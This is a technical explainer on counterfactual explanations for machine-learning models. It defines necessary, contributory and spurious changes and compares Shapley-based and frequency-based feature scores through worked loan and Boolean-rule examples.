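# Necessary, sufficient and spurious features in a counterfactual explanation

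## What a counterfactual explanation changes and the roles a change can play

A counterfactual explanation explains a machine-learning model's decision by showing an altered input for which the model decides differently. For example, if a bank's model rejects a loan application, the explanation is a somewhat different application that the model would approve. Feature attribution, the other common way of explaining a single prediction, gives each feature of the input (income, age and so on) a score for its contribution to the outcome. A counterfactual has no such scores, so a reader can see which features differ but not how much each difference contributed to the new decision.

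Early work on counterfactual explanations, most notably a 2017 paper by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, required the altered input to get the desired prediction and to lie close to the original. Researchers have since added other requirements, as Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) describe in *CEL*, a benchmark of programs that generate counterfactuals.

The original input is the query, x, and the altered input is x′. A counterfactual is valid if the model predicts a different class for x′ than for x. Its sparsity is the number of features that differ between x and x′, which *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) writes as Σᵢ 1(xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ). A sparse counterfactual therefore changes few features. A counterfactual is plausible if x′ resembles inputs that actually occur. Plausibility can be measured by the average distance from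 x′ to its nearest neighbours in the training data. Furman and colleagues instead use the likelihood of x′ under a statistical model of the data.

Researchers mostly assume that fewer changes make a better explanation, though they disagree on how few. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers commit to anything from one or two differences to as many as 30. It also cites user studies in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three differences well above those with one.

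For example, a bank approves a loan application if income is at least 40,000 and either savings are at least 10,000 or the applicant has no defaults (failures to repay a loan). The query is a 30-year-old with an income of 30,000, savings of 5,000 and one default, whom the rule rejects. A generator returns a 32-year-old with an income of 45,000, savings of 12,000 and no defaults, whom the rule approves. This counterfactual is valid, but its four changes are more than necessary, because the rule ignores age and requires only one of sufficient savings or no defaults.

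### Why generators change more than the model needs

An exact search for the nearest valid input never returns a counterfactual with a superfluous change, provided that the distance shrinks whenever a changed feature returns to its value in the query. The sum of absolute differences is one such distance. A superfluous change can be undone without making the input invalid, and undoing it would give a valid input nearer to the query. A generator that returns a superfluous change is therefore either optimizing for something besides distance or stopping its search short of the optimum.

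A counterfactual explanation can change many features without any of the changes being unnecessary. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* that the shortest path across a model's decision boundary generally changes many variables. By the argument just given, all of those changes are needed to cross the boundary.

Plausibility is another aim. Features are correlated in real people, so a generator that changes them one at a time can produce absurd advice. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) gives the example of advice to obtain a higher degree and also become younger. A generator that respects the link between education and age will raise both together, even if the model doesn't use age. The loan applicant's two extra years could have been added for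 the same reason, since saving 7,000 and raising an income by half take time.

Other generators are designed to stay close to real data. SACE is a case-based method, and in the benchmark by Furman and colleagues its counterfactuals adhered most strongly to the data but lay far from the query. If the nearest approved customer in the bank's data is 32 with good savings and a clean record, the counterfactual includes those features as well as the higher income. The benchmark compared 14 methods on 18 datasets, and no method was best on every measure. Among those that explain single decisions, DiCE and CEGP changed the fewest features. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which both contain a model of the data distribution, combined near-perfect validity with strong plausibility, while DiCE's counterfactuals tended to lie where data are sparser. This fits the idea that realism requires extra changes, although the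 benchmark only counts changes and does not test which of them were needed to alter the classifiers' decisions.

The search method can also introduce spurious changes. DiCE, the generator of Mothilal and colleagues, starts from random points, where nearly every feature differs from the query, and moves by gradient descent for at most 5,000 steps. Its loss function leaves out the number of changed features, because including it would make the loss non-convex, so Mothilal and colleagues trim the changes after the counterfactuals are generated. DiCE also returns several counterfactuals at once and favours sets whose members lie far apart. A difference in age adds to that distance whether or not the model uses age. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, warn that gradient methods can settle in poor local minima and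 "spectacularly overshoot the necessary changes". Exact optimisation can avoid this and prove that its answer is minimal, but it scales less well.

Language models have a similar problem when they explain themselves. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports on models asked to edit an input so that their own prediction would change. The edits were almost always valid but far larger than necessary. When told to keep the edit minimal, the models generally changed too little to alter the prediction.

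### Putting the changes back

The obvious remedy is to undo a change and run the model again. To get a counterfactual with a single change, *FASTER-CE* (Sharma, Gee and colleagues, 2022) sets every other feature back to its value in the query and checks whether the result is still valid, though it may be less realistic. The same operation, reversion, also shows what each change does. Here it is for the loan, with one or two changes undone at a time.

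| Put back | Income | Savings | Defaults | Age | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 45,000 | 12,000 | 0 | 32 | approve |
| income | 30,000 | 12,000 | 0 | 32 | reject |
| savings | 45,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 32 | approve |
| defaults | 45,000 | 12,000 | 1 | 32 | approve |
| age | 45,000 | 12,000 | 0 | 30 | approve |
| savings and defaults | 45,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 32 | reject |
| savings and age | 45,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 30 | approve |
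| defaults and age | 45,000 | 12,000 | 1 | 30 | approve |
| income and any one other | 30,000 | varies | varies | varies | reject |

Reverting income alone makes the counterfactual invalid, so the income change is necessary. Reverting either savings or defaults alone leaves it valid, but reverting both makes it invalid, so each of these changes is contributory, meaning that it matters only in combination. Reverting age never affects validity, so the age change is spurious. (In work on image and language models, "spurious" more often describes a cue that the model uses but should not.) The three-way division comes from *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023).

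For the exact definitions, let C be the set of all changes, here income, savings, defaults and age. For any subset T of C, let v(T) = 1 if the prediction flips when the query receives the changes in T and no others, and v(T) = 0 if it does not. Then v(∅) = 0, because that is the query itself, and v(C) = 1, because that is the counterfactual. A set T with v(T) = 1 is a sufficient set. To revert a change i is to remove it from the set, and the three roles are:

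- i is necessary if v(C \ {i}) = 0.
- i is spurious if v(T ∪ {i}) = v(T) for every T ⊆ C \ {i}.
- i is contributory if v(C \ {i}) = 1 and yet v(T ∪ {i}) ≠ v(T) for at least one T ⊆ C \ {i}.

Every change has exactly one of these roles. In the loan example, six of the 16 subsets are sufficient, and the smallest are {income, savings} and {income, defaults}.

The tests differ greatly in how many model queries they need. Testing whether a change is necessary takes one query. Showing that a change is spurious requires comparing v with and without it for every combination of the other changes, which takes eight comparisons for four changes and more than half a million for 20. Single and paired reversions settle the loan case only because the rule is readable and does not include age. If a model's rule cannot be read, a change that appears spurious in these small tests might still matter in a larger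 combination.

Reversion also undoes each change completely, so the three roles don't show whether a smaller change would have been enough. The income change is necessary, for example, but an increase of 10,000 would have worked as well as the 15,000 the generator chose.

A role belongs to a change within one particular counterfactual. It is not a property of the feature. Savings can play all three roles for the same applicant under the same rule:

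- In the counterfactual above, the rise to 12,000 is contributory.
- Suppose the generator leaves the default on the record and changes only income and savings. Now approval depends on the savings, and the same rise to 12,000 is necessary.
- Suppose it clears the default but lifts savings only to 8,000. That falls short of the threshold, so the savings change is spurious, and clearing the default becomes necessary.

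A statement such as "savings are necessary for this model" therefore has no truth value until someone names the query and the counterfactual.

### Two directions of testing

All these tests start at the counterfactual x′ and go back towards the query x. Starting at x and going forward gives different answers. If the rejected applicant gets only the higher income, the rule still rejects, because savings are low and the default remains. None of the other three changes works alone either. So no single feature decides the outcome when we start from x, although income does when we start from x′.

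The contradiction disappears once it is clear which prediction the words refer to. With x and x′ fixed, each single-feature test has two descriptions:

| Test | If the class switches, then for the new prediction | and for the old prediction |
|---|---|---|
| change feature i alone in x | the change is sufficient alone, v({i}) = 1 | the old value was necessary |
| revert feature i alone in x′ | the change is necessary, v(C \ {i}) = 0 | the old value is sufficient alone, with the rest as in x′ |

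Thus, if a value is necessary for the old prediction, changing it is enough on its own to produce the new one. An income of 30,000 is not necessary for rejection, but it is sufficient in this sense, because even an otherwise perfect application with that income is rejected.

Papers use "necessary" and "sufficient" for different directions, often without stating which. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) starts from the query. It treats a value as necessary, in the sense of a "but-for" cause, if changing that value alone changes the prediction, and as sufficient if the prediction holds whatever happens to the other features. Income in the loan case is not necessary by this test, although it is by the reversion test.

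Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) name the two directions separately in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*. "Input-to-reference" puts values from a comparison case into the query and is used to study the alternative prediction. "Reference-to-input" puts the query's values into the comparison case and is used to study the original prediction. They also observe that the best-known causal definition of necessity, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, amounts to the negated factor being sufficient for the other outcome, as the table shows.

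Their own measure of necessity is instead the share of cases with a given outcome that include the factor. If each of the 16 combinations of loan changes is counted once, income scores 6/6 because all six approved combinations include the higher income. Savings and defaults score 4/6 each. Age scores 3/6, which looks like partial necessity but is only the share expected by chance.

The number of features that must change can also depend on the direction of the flip. Sun and colleagues count how many features of a query must take typical values before the prediction flips, and how many features of a typical case must take the query's values before it flips the other way. In their credit example, the query is an applicant who rents a home, has a high-school education and wants a loan of over 10,000, and the model rates the risk as high. Two features have to change to lower the rating. In the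 typical low-risk case, switching to the larger loan is enough to raise it. The loan rule above also requires two changes to win approval and one reversion to lose it.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) sets a stricter standard: a part of the query is a necessary reason if changing exactly that part always changes the decision, whatever the new values are. The rejected application has no necessary reason of this kind, since income could also change to 20,000 and leave the application rejected. The paper's "sufficient reasons" consist of new values. In the weakest version, which covers nearly all existing generators, any set of new values that flips the decision qualifies as a whole, so the loan counterfactual qualifies, including the age of 32.

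### The Shapley value of a change

Many attribution methods are based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. In a counterfactual, the contributors are the changes made to the query. Applying them all one at a time, in some order, shows how much each change alters the model's output when it is added. A change's Shapley value is the average of that difference over every possible order.

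When the quantity of interest is the predicted class (and not the model's underlying score), a change earns credit only at the moment the decision flips. Age never flips the loan decision, so it is enough to go through the six orders of the other three changes:

| Order | Change that flips the decision |
|---|---|
| income, savings, defaults | savings |
| income, defaults, savings | defaults |
| savings, income, defaults | income |
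| defaults, income, savings | income |
| savings, defaults, income | income |
| defaults, savings, income | income |

Income gets 4/6 = 2/3, savings and defaults get 1/6 each, and age gets 0. The values add up to 1 because the decision changes from rejection to approval once in each order.

With n changes the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S of C that do not contain i. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For savings, with n = 4, the difference in the second bracket is 1 only when income is already in place and defaults are not, that is for S = {income} and S = {income, age}. Both carry a weight of 1/12, which makes 1/6 again. For a spurious change every difference in the sum is zero, so its Shapley value is always 0. Vidal and Ferry note that the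 exact calculation is NP-hard in general, since the number of subsets doubles with each additional feature, and practical methods mostly estimate it from a sample.

The scores are the same whether one starts from the query and makes the changes or starts from the counterfactual x′ and undoes them. Undoing the changes one by one goes through the same orders backwards, and each change makes the same difference at its turn. Income scores 2/3 either way, although it is necessary when one starts from the counterfactual and has no effect by itself when one starts from the query.

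## A rule on six features in which every role occurs

In the loan example, savings and defaults were interchangeable. Either change completed the approval, and both had a Shapley value of 1/6. In the example Albini and colleagues used to introduce the three roles, one contributory change has more influence than the others. That example is still small enough to check by hand.

The input has six features, each either 0 or 1. The query has the value 1 everywhere, and the counterfactual sets features 1 to 5 to 0:

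x = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)

x′ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1)

The classifier F returns class 1 if the following condition holds, and class 0 otherwise:

x₁ or (x₂ and (x₃ or x₄))

An input is therefore in class 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. Otherwise, feature 2 and at least one of features 3 and 4 must be 1. The query belongs to class 1 and x′ to class 0, so the counterfactual is valid. Returning features to their query values gives the following results.

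| Put back | Resulting input | Class | Still valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | yes |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | no |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | yes |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | yes |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | yes |
| 5 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | no |
| 2 and 4 | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | no |
| 3 and 4 | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | yes |

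Change 1 is necessary, because reverting it alone restores class 1. Changes 2, 3 and 4 are contributory. Reverting any one of them alone has no effect, but reverting 2 along with either 3 or 4 makes the counterfactual invalid. Reverting 3 and 4 together has no effect, so someone who tried only that pair might think both are spurious. Change 5 is spurious, since the rule does not contain feature 5. Feature 6 has the same value in x and x′, so it is not a change and has no role.

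The difference between contributory and spurious changes has a counterpart in the theory of causation. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues use Joseph Halpern's definition, by which a feature's value is an "actual cause" of a prediction if changing it would change the prediction under some setting of the other features. No single change to the query produces class 0, so it has no but-for cause. The values of features 1 to 4 are actual causes, and those of features 5 and 6 are not. Actual causation separates the features that matter from those that don't, but it doesn't distinguish the necessary change 1 from change 3.

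### The smallest sufficient sets

Ten of the 32 subsets of the five changes are sufficient. Each contains change 1 and either change 2 or both 3 and 4. Two of the ten, {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, stop being sufficient if any change is removed.

These two sets determine all the roles because the example is monotone, meaning that adding changes to a sufficient set never undoes the flip. In a monotone case, a necessary change belongs to every smallest sufficient set, a contributory change to some but not all, and a spurious change to none.

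The same information can be given as a list of the smallest sets of reversions that make x′ invalid. From the table, these are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. Each shares at least one member with both {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, and none of its proper subsets does. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, describe this relation for explanations in general. They call a smallest set of features whose values guarantee the prediction an abductive explanation, and a smallest set whose alteration can change the prediction a contrastive explanation. Each abductive explanation is a minimal "hitting set" of the contrastive ones, which is a smallest set that shares a member with every one of them, and the reverse also holds. For the query here, {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4} are the abductive explanations, and {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4} are the contrastive ones. The contrastive explanations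 match the sufficient sets exactly because a feature with two values can change in only one way. With more values, a contrastive explanation may rely on a value that x′ does not contain.

The rule used here differs from the published formula. Albini and colleagues print the classifier as "x₁ and (x₂ or (x₃ and x₄))". Under that rule, putting feature 1 back in x′ would leave the class at 0, so change 1 would not be necessary. The smallest sufficient sets would be {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, but the paper lists {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. The printed formula correctly describes which changes suffice, namely change 1 together with either change 2 or both 3 and 4. Swapping "and" with "or" turns it into the classifier used here.

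### Counting the orders

A change's Shapley value is the share of orders in which it flips the class, as long as no change ever undoes the flip. Five changes can be made in 120 orders, but change 5 never affects the class. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022), a paper on computing Shapley values for decision trees, notes that such "dummy players" can be left out without affecting the other players' values. Only the 24 orders of changes 1 to 4 therefore need to be counted.

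If a set of k changes comes before a given change, there are k! ways to arrange that set and (3 − k)! ways to arrange the changes after it. For each change, the table lists the sets that can come before it when it flips the class.

| Change | Already made when it flips the class | Orders | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2}, {2, 3}, {2, 4}, {3, 4} or {2, 3, 4} | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 6 = 14 | 7/12 |
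| 2 | {1}, {1, 3} or {1, 4} | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 3/12 |
| 3 | {1, 4} | 2 | 1/12 |
| 4 | {1, 3} | 2 | 1/12 |

Change 2 scores three times as much as change 3 because it needs only change 1 to be in place. Change 3 needs both 1 and 4, and it has to come before change 2, which would otherwise have flipped the class already.

### Scores from counting changes

A much simpler way to score features is to count how often they change. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues proposed generating a set of counterfactuals for the same query and scoring each feature by the fraction of them in which its value differs from the query's. They wanted to measure necessity, meaning how often changing a feature alone changes the prediction. Measuring that over all possible inputs would take too much computation, so they count changes in the counterfactuals that a generator finds. Albini and colleagues later named the score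 CF-Freq.

Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark (2025) still use this fraction in *FLEX*, averaging it over groups of similar inputs and over whole datasets. They hypothesize that a feature modified often "may play an important role in altering the model's prediction". In one test, they used DiCE to generate ten counterfactuals for each of 200 traffic accidents that a model classed as severe. Driving experience had the highest average frequency, 0.34, and road surface the lowest, 0.10. These figures show how often DiCE changed each feature. They show how often the change was needed only if DiCE made no superfluous changes, which the test does not check. However, most of the counterfactuals changed at most two features, which leaves less room for superfluous changes.

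The six-feature example has one counterfactual, so every changed feature has a CF-Freq of 1, including feature 5. More counterfactuals would only partly fix this. If a generator returned each of the ten sufficient combinations once, feature 1 would score 1, feature 2 would score 0.8, features 3 and 4 would score 0.6, and feature 5 would still score 0.5. If the generator always changed feature 5 to keep its counterfactuals realistic, feature 5 would score 1.

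Shapley values for a single flip add up to 1, while the CF-Freq scores here add up to 5. To compare the two, Albini and colleagues define normalised CF-Freq, in which each counterfactual has one unit of credit to share equally among its changes. If C(x′) is the set of changes in x′, the score of feature i is

Ψ̂ᵢ = average over all x′ in X′ of [ 1/|C(x′)| if i is in C(x′), and 0 otherwise ],

where X′ is the set of counterfactuals. With five changes, each gets 1/5.

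### Shapley values on the predicted class

The Shapley score in this comparison derives from SHAP, a widely used attribution method. SHAP simulates the absence of a feature by replacing its value with values from a background dataset, usually the training data. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) introduced CF-SHAP, which uses counterfactuals for the query as the background, so that the scores explain the contrast with inputs that the model classifies differently. Albini and colleagues adapted CF-SHAP into a binary version, BIN-CF-SHAP, which uses the predicted class F instead of the model's numerical output.

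Formally, BIN-CF-SHAP is the Shapley value of the function

v(S) = average over all x′ in X′ of F(x on S, x′ elsewhere),

where S is a set of features that keep their query values and the other features take their values from x′. The query's class counts as 1 and the counterfactual class as 0. With several counterfactuals, one can work out the Shapley values for each of them separately and then take the average. *The Explanation Game* (2019) calls the separate problems single-reference games.

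This function counts features that keep their old values, whereas the orders above counted changes. The two functions are duals, so one measures what a set achieves by itself and the other measures what is lost without it. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) notes that a game and its dual have equal Shapley values, so the BIN-CF-SHAP scores equal those already derived.

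| Feature | Role | BIN-CF-SHAP | CF-Freq | Normalised CF-Freq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | necessary | 7/12 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 2 | contributory | 3/12 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 3 | contributory | 1/12 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 4 | contributory | 1/12 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 5 | spurious | 0 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 6 | unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The frequency scores only separate changed features from unchanged ones. BIN-CF-SHAP ranks the necessary change first and gives the spurious one a score of zero. Albini and colleagues use this difference to argue for BIN-CF-SHAP over frequency scores.

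Duality also explains how the paper's formula could be wrong while the scores beside it are right. The printed rule and the corrected one are duals, so both give 7/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12. But no change is necessary under the printed rule, so a score of 7/12 does not by itself show that change 1 is necessary.

### When the two scores agree

The scores differ here because x′ would stay valid without some of its changes. Albini and colleagues call a counterfactual maximally sparse if reverting any non-empty set of its changes makes it invalid. Equivalently, C is sufficient and no smaller subset of it is. The counterfactual x′ is not maximally sparse, but two others built from it are. One makes only changes 1 and 2, and the other makes only changes 1, 3 and 4. The second has three changes, so a maximally sparse counterfactual need not have the fewest changes possible.

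Their main theorem is that BIN-CF-SHAP and normalised CF-Freq give every feature the same score if all the counterfactuals in X′ are maximally sparse. A short proof follows from counting orders:

1. Take one counterfactual with its set of changes C. A feature outside C has the same value in x and x′, so it never affects the class, and both methods give it 0.
2. Make the changes in C one at a time, in any order. Until the last one is in place, at least one feature still has its query value. By maximal sparsity the prediction is then still that of the query.
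3. The last change therefore flips the class and earns all the credit for that order. Each of the |C| changes comes last in the same share of orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/|C|.
4. Normalised CF-Freq also gives each change 1/|C|. The two methods agree on every counterfactual, so they agree on the average.

Albini and colleagues derive the same result from general properties of the Shapley value, chiefly that players with equal effects get equal shares. They also extend the result to other power indices that divide credit equally when every member of a group is needed.

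Suppose a generator returns the two sparse counterfactuals {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. Each change scores 1/2 in the first and 1/3 in the second. By either method, the averages are 5/12 for feature 1, 3/12 for feature 2 and 2/12 each for features 3 and 4. These differ from the scores for x′, although the query and the classifier are the same. If the generator returns only {1, 2}, features 3 and 4 score 0, and the reader cannot tell that they offer an alternative to feature 2.

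Albini and colleagues also describe maximal sparsity as the requirement that all changes be necessary. This is equivalent to the full definition in a monotone case but weaker in general. Suppose a counterfactual has changes 1, 2 and 3, and the only sufficient sets are {1} and {1, 2, 3}. Reverting any one change makes it invalid, so all three are necessary. But reverting 2 and 3 together leaves it valid, so it is not maximally sparse. The Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, while normalised CF-Freq gives 1/3 to each, so the theorem needs the full definition.

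Within a maximally sparse counterfactual, the class-based scores are all equal, so they cannot rank the changes. Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023), in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, avoid this by using the model's numerical output. Their method, CounterShapley, computes Shapley values between a query and one counterfactual, which they assume to be irreducible (their term for maximally sparse). In their example, a credit card applicant aged 20 with a salary of $1,200 would be approved at age 28 with a salary of $4,000. Together the two changes raise the model's score from 0.2 to 0.95, past the threshold of 0.5, but neither is enough alone. BIN-CF-SHAP would give each change 1/2. CounterShapley gives salary 53.3% and age 46.7%, because salary moves the score slightly more. This ranks the changes by their influence on the score, although both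 are equally indispensable to the decision.

### Weak maximal sparsity

A weaker requirement is that a counterfactual contain no spurious changes, even if it has more changes than it needs. Albini and colleagues call this weak maximal sparsity. In the example, they list three sets of changes that meet it, {1, 2}, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4}. The last set would still be a counterfactual without change 2, or without both 3 and 4, but each of its changes matters in some combination. The set {1, 2, 3} does not qualify, because change 3 can do nothing without change 4 and is therefore spurious there.

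The printed definition does not match this list. It requires that, for every change i, some set S of other changes exists such that reverting S and i together makes x′ invalid. Every counterfactual satisfies this, because S can be all the other changes, and reverting everything gives back the query. All ten sufficient sets would therefore qualify, including those with change 5. The intended condition must be that reverting S leaves x′ valid and also reverting i makes it invalid. S = {2} meets this condition for change 3 in the set {1, 2, 3, 4}, because {1, 3, 4} is sufficient and {1, 4} is not, but no such S exists for change 5.

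With the three sets on the list, the Shapley values can be computed without going through any orders. Each maximally sparse set gets a weight of 1. Any other set on the list gets 1 minus the weights of the listed sets it contains, which for {1, 2, 3, 4} is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The negative weight corrects for counting the overlap twice. Each set then divides its weight equally among its members:

- Feature 1 is in all three sets and gets 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 = 7/12.
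- Feature 2 gets 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/12.
- Features 3 and 4 get 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 each.

Game theorists call these weights Harsanyi dividends. In *Building a Bridge Between the Shapley Value, Prime Implicants and Counterfactual Explanations*, Willot (2026) investigates a related shortcut that computes Shapley values from a list of explanations and gives upper and lower bounds while the list is incomplete.

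Albini and colleagues use the weights to state exactly when the two scores agree for a single counterfactual. Their condition, equal maximal sparsity, requires the sums above to be the same for every change. They acknowledge that in practice this means requiring equal BIN-CF-SHAP values, so it does little to help someone choose counterfactuals. It does show that the scores can agree without maximal sparsity. If any two of three changes flip the class, each change scores 1/3 by both methods, though none is necessary.

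### Searching for a maximally sparse counterfactual

Any counterfactual contains a maximally sparse one, because we can always take a sufficient set of the smallest size. For their experiments, Albini and colleagues wrote a search that starts from a given counterfactual and looks for the set of this kind that requires the least change to the input. It reverts one change at a time and goes as deep as it can before backtracking. A set that remains valid enters a list of successes and replaces the set it came from. An invalid set enters a list of failures, and the search goes no further down that branch.

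On the six-feature example, taking the features in numerical order, it runs as follows:

1. It starts with {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, which is valid.
2. It reverts 1. The remaining set {2, 3, 4, 5} is invalid, so this branch ends.
3. It restores 1 and reverts 2. The set {1, 3, 4, 5} is valid and replaces the starting set in the list of successes.
4. From there, reverting 1, 3 or 4 fails, but reverting 5 gives {1, 3, 4}, which is valid. Every further reversion fails, so {1, 3, 4} stays on the list.
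5. Back at the starting set, it reverts 3 and gets {1, 2, 4, 5}. Reverting 4 and then 5 leads to {1, 2}. Neither {1} nor {2} is valid alone, so {1, 2} stays on the list.
6. It backs up to {1, 2, 4, 5} and reverts 5, which gives {1, 2, 4}. This set is valid and joins the list. It could still lose change 4, but {1, 2} is already on the list, so the search does not visit it again.
7. It reverts 4 and then 5 from the starting set and explores what is left in the same way.

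Step 6 reveals a flaw in the algorithm as printed. The algorithm removes a set from the list of successes only when the search visits a valid set directly below it. Since the search skips {1, 2} the second time, the algorithm never removes {1, 2, 4}. It also never removes {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 5} or {1, 2, 3, 4}. The search finishes with six sets, of which only {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4} are maximally sparse. By then it has tested 26 of the 32 subsets, one of them twice.

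In the last step, the algorithm computes the cost of each set on the list and returns the set with the lowest cost. It never returns any of the four surplus sets, because they all contain {1, 2} and so have a higher cost than {1, 2} under any measure that rises with every added change. The choice between {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4} depends on the features. Albini and colleagues measure how many percentile points each feature moves within the data and add up these shifts to get the cost. If change 1 moves 10 percentile points, change 2 moves 50, and changes 3 and 4 move 15 each, then {1, 3, 4} has a cost of 40 and {1, 2} has a cost of 60, so the search returns the set with more changes.

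Someone who needs only one maximally sparse counterfactual, not necessarily the smallest, can find it with far fewer tests in a monotone case. They only need to try reverting each change once and keep every reversion that leaves the counterfactual valid. Testing features 1 to 5 in order gives {1, 3, 4}, and testing them in reverse gives {1, 2}. Either order takes five tests.

Both procedures can fail if the case is not monotone. The depth-first search abandons a branch at the first invalid set because it assumes that no subset of it is valid. In the earlier example where only {1} and {1, 2, 3} are sufficient, it would start with all three changes, find that every pair fails, and return the original counterfactual without testing change 1 alone.

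## Small rules for which the Shapley value does not reveal the roles

In the six-feature example, the necessary change had the highest Shapley value and the spurious change had a value of zero. It is tempting to conclude that the scores show the roles in general, but a few very small rules show that they do not. Here w(T) stands for what the loan example called v(T), which is 1 if the changes in T are sufficient and 0 if they are not. (BIN-CF-SHAP uses v for a different function.)

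### Both changes needed, or either one enough

Suppose a counterfactual for a rejected loan application raises the applicant's income and clears a default. Lender A approves only if both changes are made, and lender B approves if either change is made.

| Changes made | w for lender A | w for lender B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| income | 0 | 1 |
| default | 0 | 1 |
| income and default | 1 | 1 |

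Lender A rejects the application again if either change is reverted, so both changes are necessary. Lender B still approves it if only one is reverted, so both are contributory. Yet each change has a Shapley value of 1/2 with either lender. Whichever change is made second flips lender A's decision, and whichever is made first flips lender B's. Each change comes first in one of the two orders and second in the other, so it flips each lender's decision in one order out of two.

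The two rules are duals of each other. The dual of w is

w\*(T) = w(C) − w(C \ T).

Since w(C) = 1, w\*(T) is 1 exactly when reverting the changes in T makes the counterfactual invalid. Abe (2026) explains the same idea with voters in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, where the original game records which groups can pass a proposal and the dual records which groups can block one. Reverting one change is enough to block lender A's approval, but blocking lender B's requires reverting both.

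A game and its dual have the same Shapley values because, as with the loan, undoing the changes goes through the same orders backwards. If P is the set of changes that come before change i in some order, then i contributes to the dual

w\*(P ∪ {i}) − w\*(P) = w(C \ P) − w(C \ (P ∪ {i})).

The right-hand side is what i contributes to w in the reverse order.

A change is necessary if w(C \ {i}) = 0, which is the same as w\*({i}) = 1. Duality therefore turns a necessary change into one that is sufficient alone, and the Shapley value gives the change the same score in both games. One of Abe's lemmas states that "all needed" and "any one enough" are duals for any number of changes, so with n changes each scores 1/n under both rules. Abe's main theorem shows that this property, self-duality, and four other conditions together uniquely determine the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value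 applied to voting games.

The two versions of the six-feature rule showed that a change can have a high score without being necessary, and the score can be much higher than the 7/12 in that example. Suppose there are ten changes, of which change 1 is sufficient alone and the other nine are sufficient only together. Change 1 flips the class in every order except those in which it comes last, so it scores 9/10, although reverting it alone has no effect. If instead all ten changes are necessary, each scores only 1/10. Therefore, no cut-off can separate necessary changes from contributory ones across different rules.

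### What the ranking guarantees in a monotone case

Comparing scores within a single monotone case is more reliable, because a necessary change always scores strictly higher than one that is not necessary. To prove this, suppose there are n changes, where change i is necessary and change j is not.

1. Exactly one change flips the class in each order, because no later change can undo the flip. The Shapley value of a change is the share of orders in which it does this.
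2. Every sufficient set contains i. All the other changes together are not sufficient without i, so no smaller set of them is either.
3. Take any order in which j flips the class. The changes in place at that point form a sufficient set, so i is among them and came earlier. Now swap i and j. In the new order, i completes the same set, and nothing before it was sufficient because i was missing. So i flips the class. Different orders remain different after the swap, so i flips the class in at least as many orders as j.
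4. The orders that end with i are extra. In each of them i flips the class, by step 2. Swapping i and j would put j last, where it flips nothing, because the other changes together are already sufficient. These orders are 1/n of the total, so i scores at least 1/n more than j.

The orders that end with i followed by j are also extra, because step 3 only produces orders in which j comes before i. Counting them raises the minimum lead to 1/(n − 1). If we leave out age, the first loan example has three changes and income leads savings by 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2, which is the minimum for n = 3.

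All necessary changes in a monotone case have the same score, because none of them has any effect without the others. This score is also the highest, so someone with exact Shapley values needs only one more model query to find the necessary changes. If reverting one of the top-scoring changes makes the counterfactual invalid, the necessary changes are exactly those tied for the top score. If the counterfactual stays valid, no change is necessary. A change scoring below 1/n is never necessary, since the scores average 1/n.

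A spurious change always scores zero. In a monotone case no other change does, because a contributory change makes a difference in at least one combination and monotonicity rules out negative differences that could cancel it. But a contributory change's score can be tiny. With 20 changes, one that matters only when a particular nine of the others, and no more, are in place scores 1/1,847,560. An estimate from a few thousand randomly sampled orders would almost certainly be zero.

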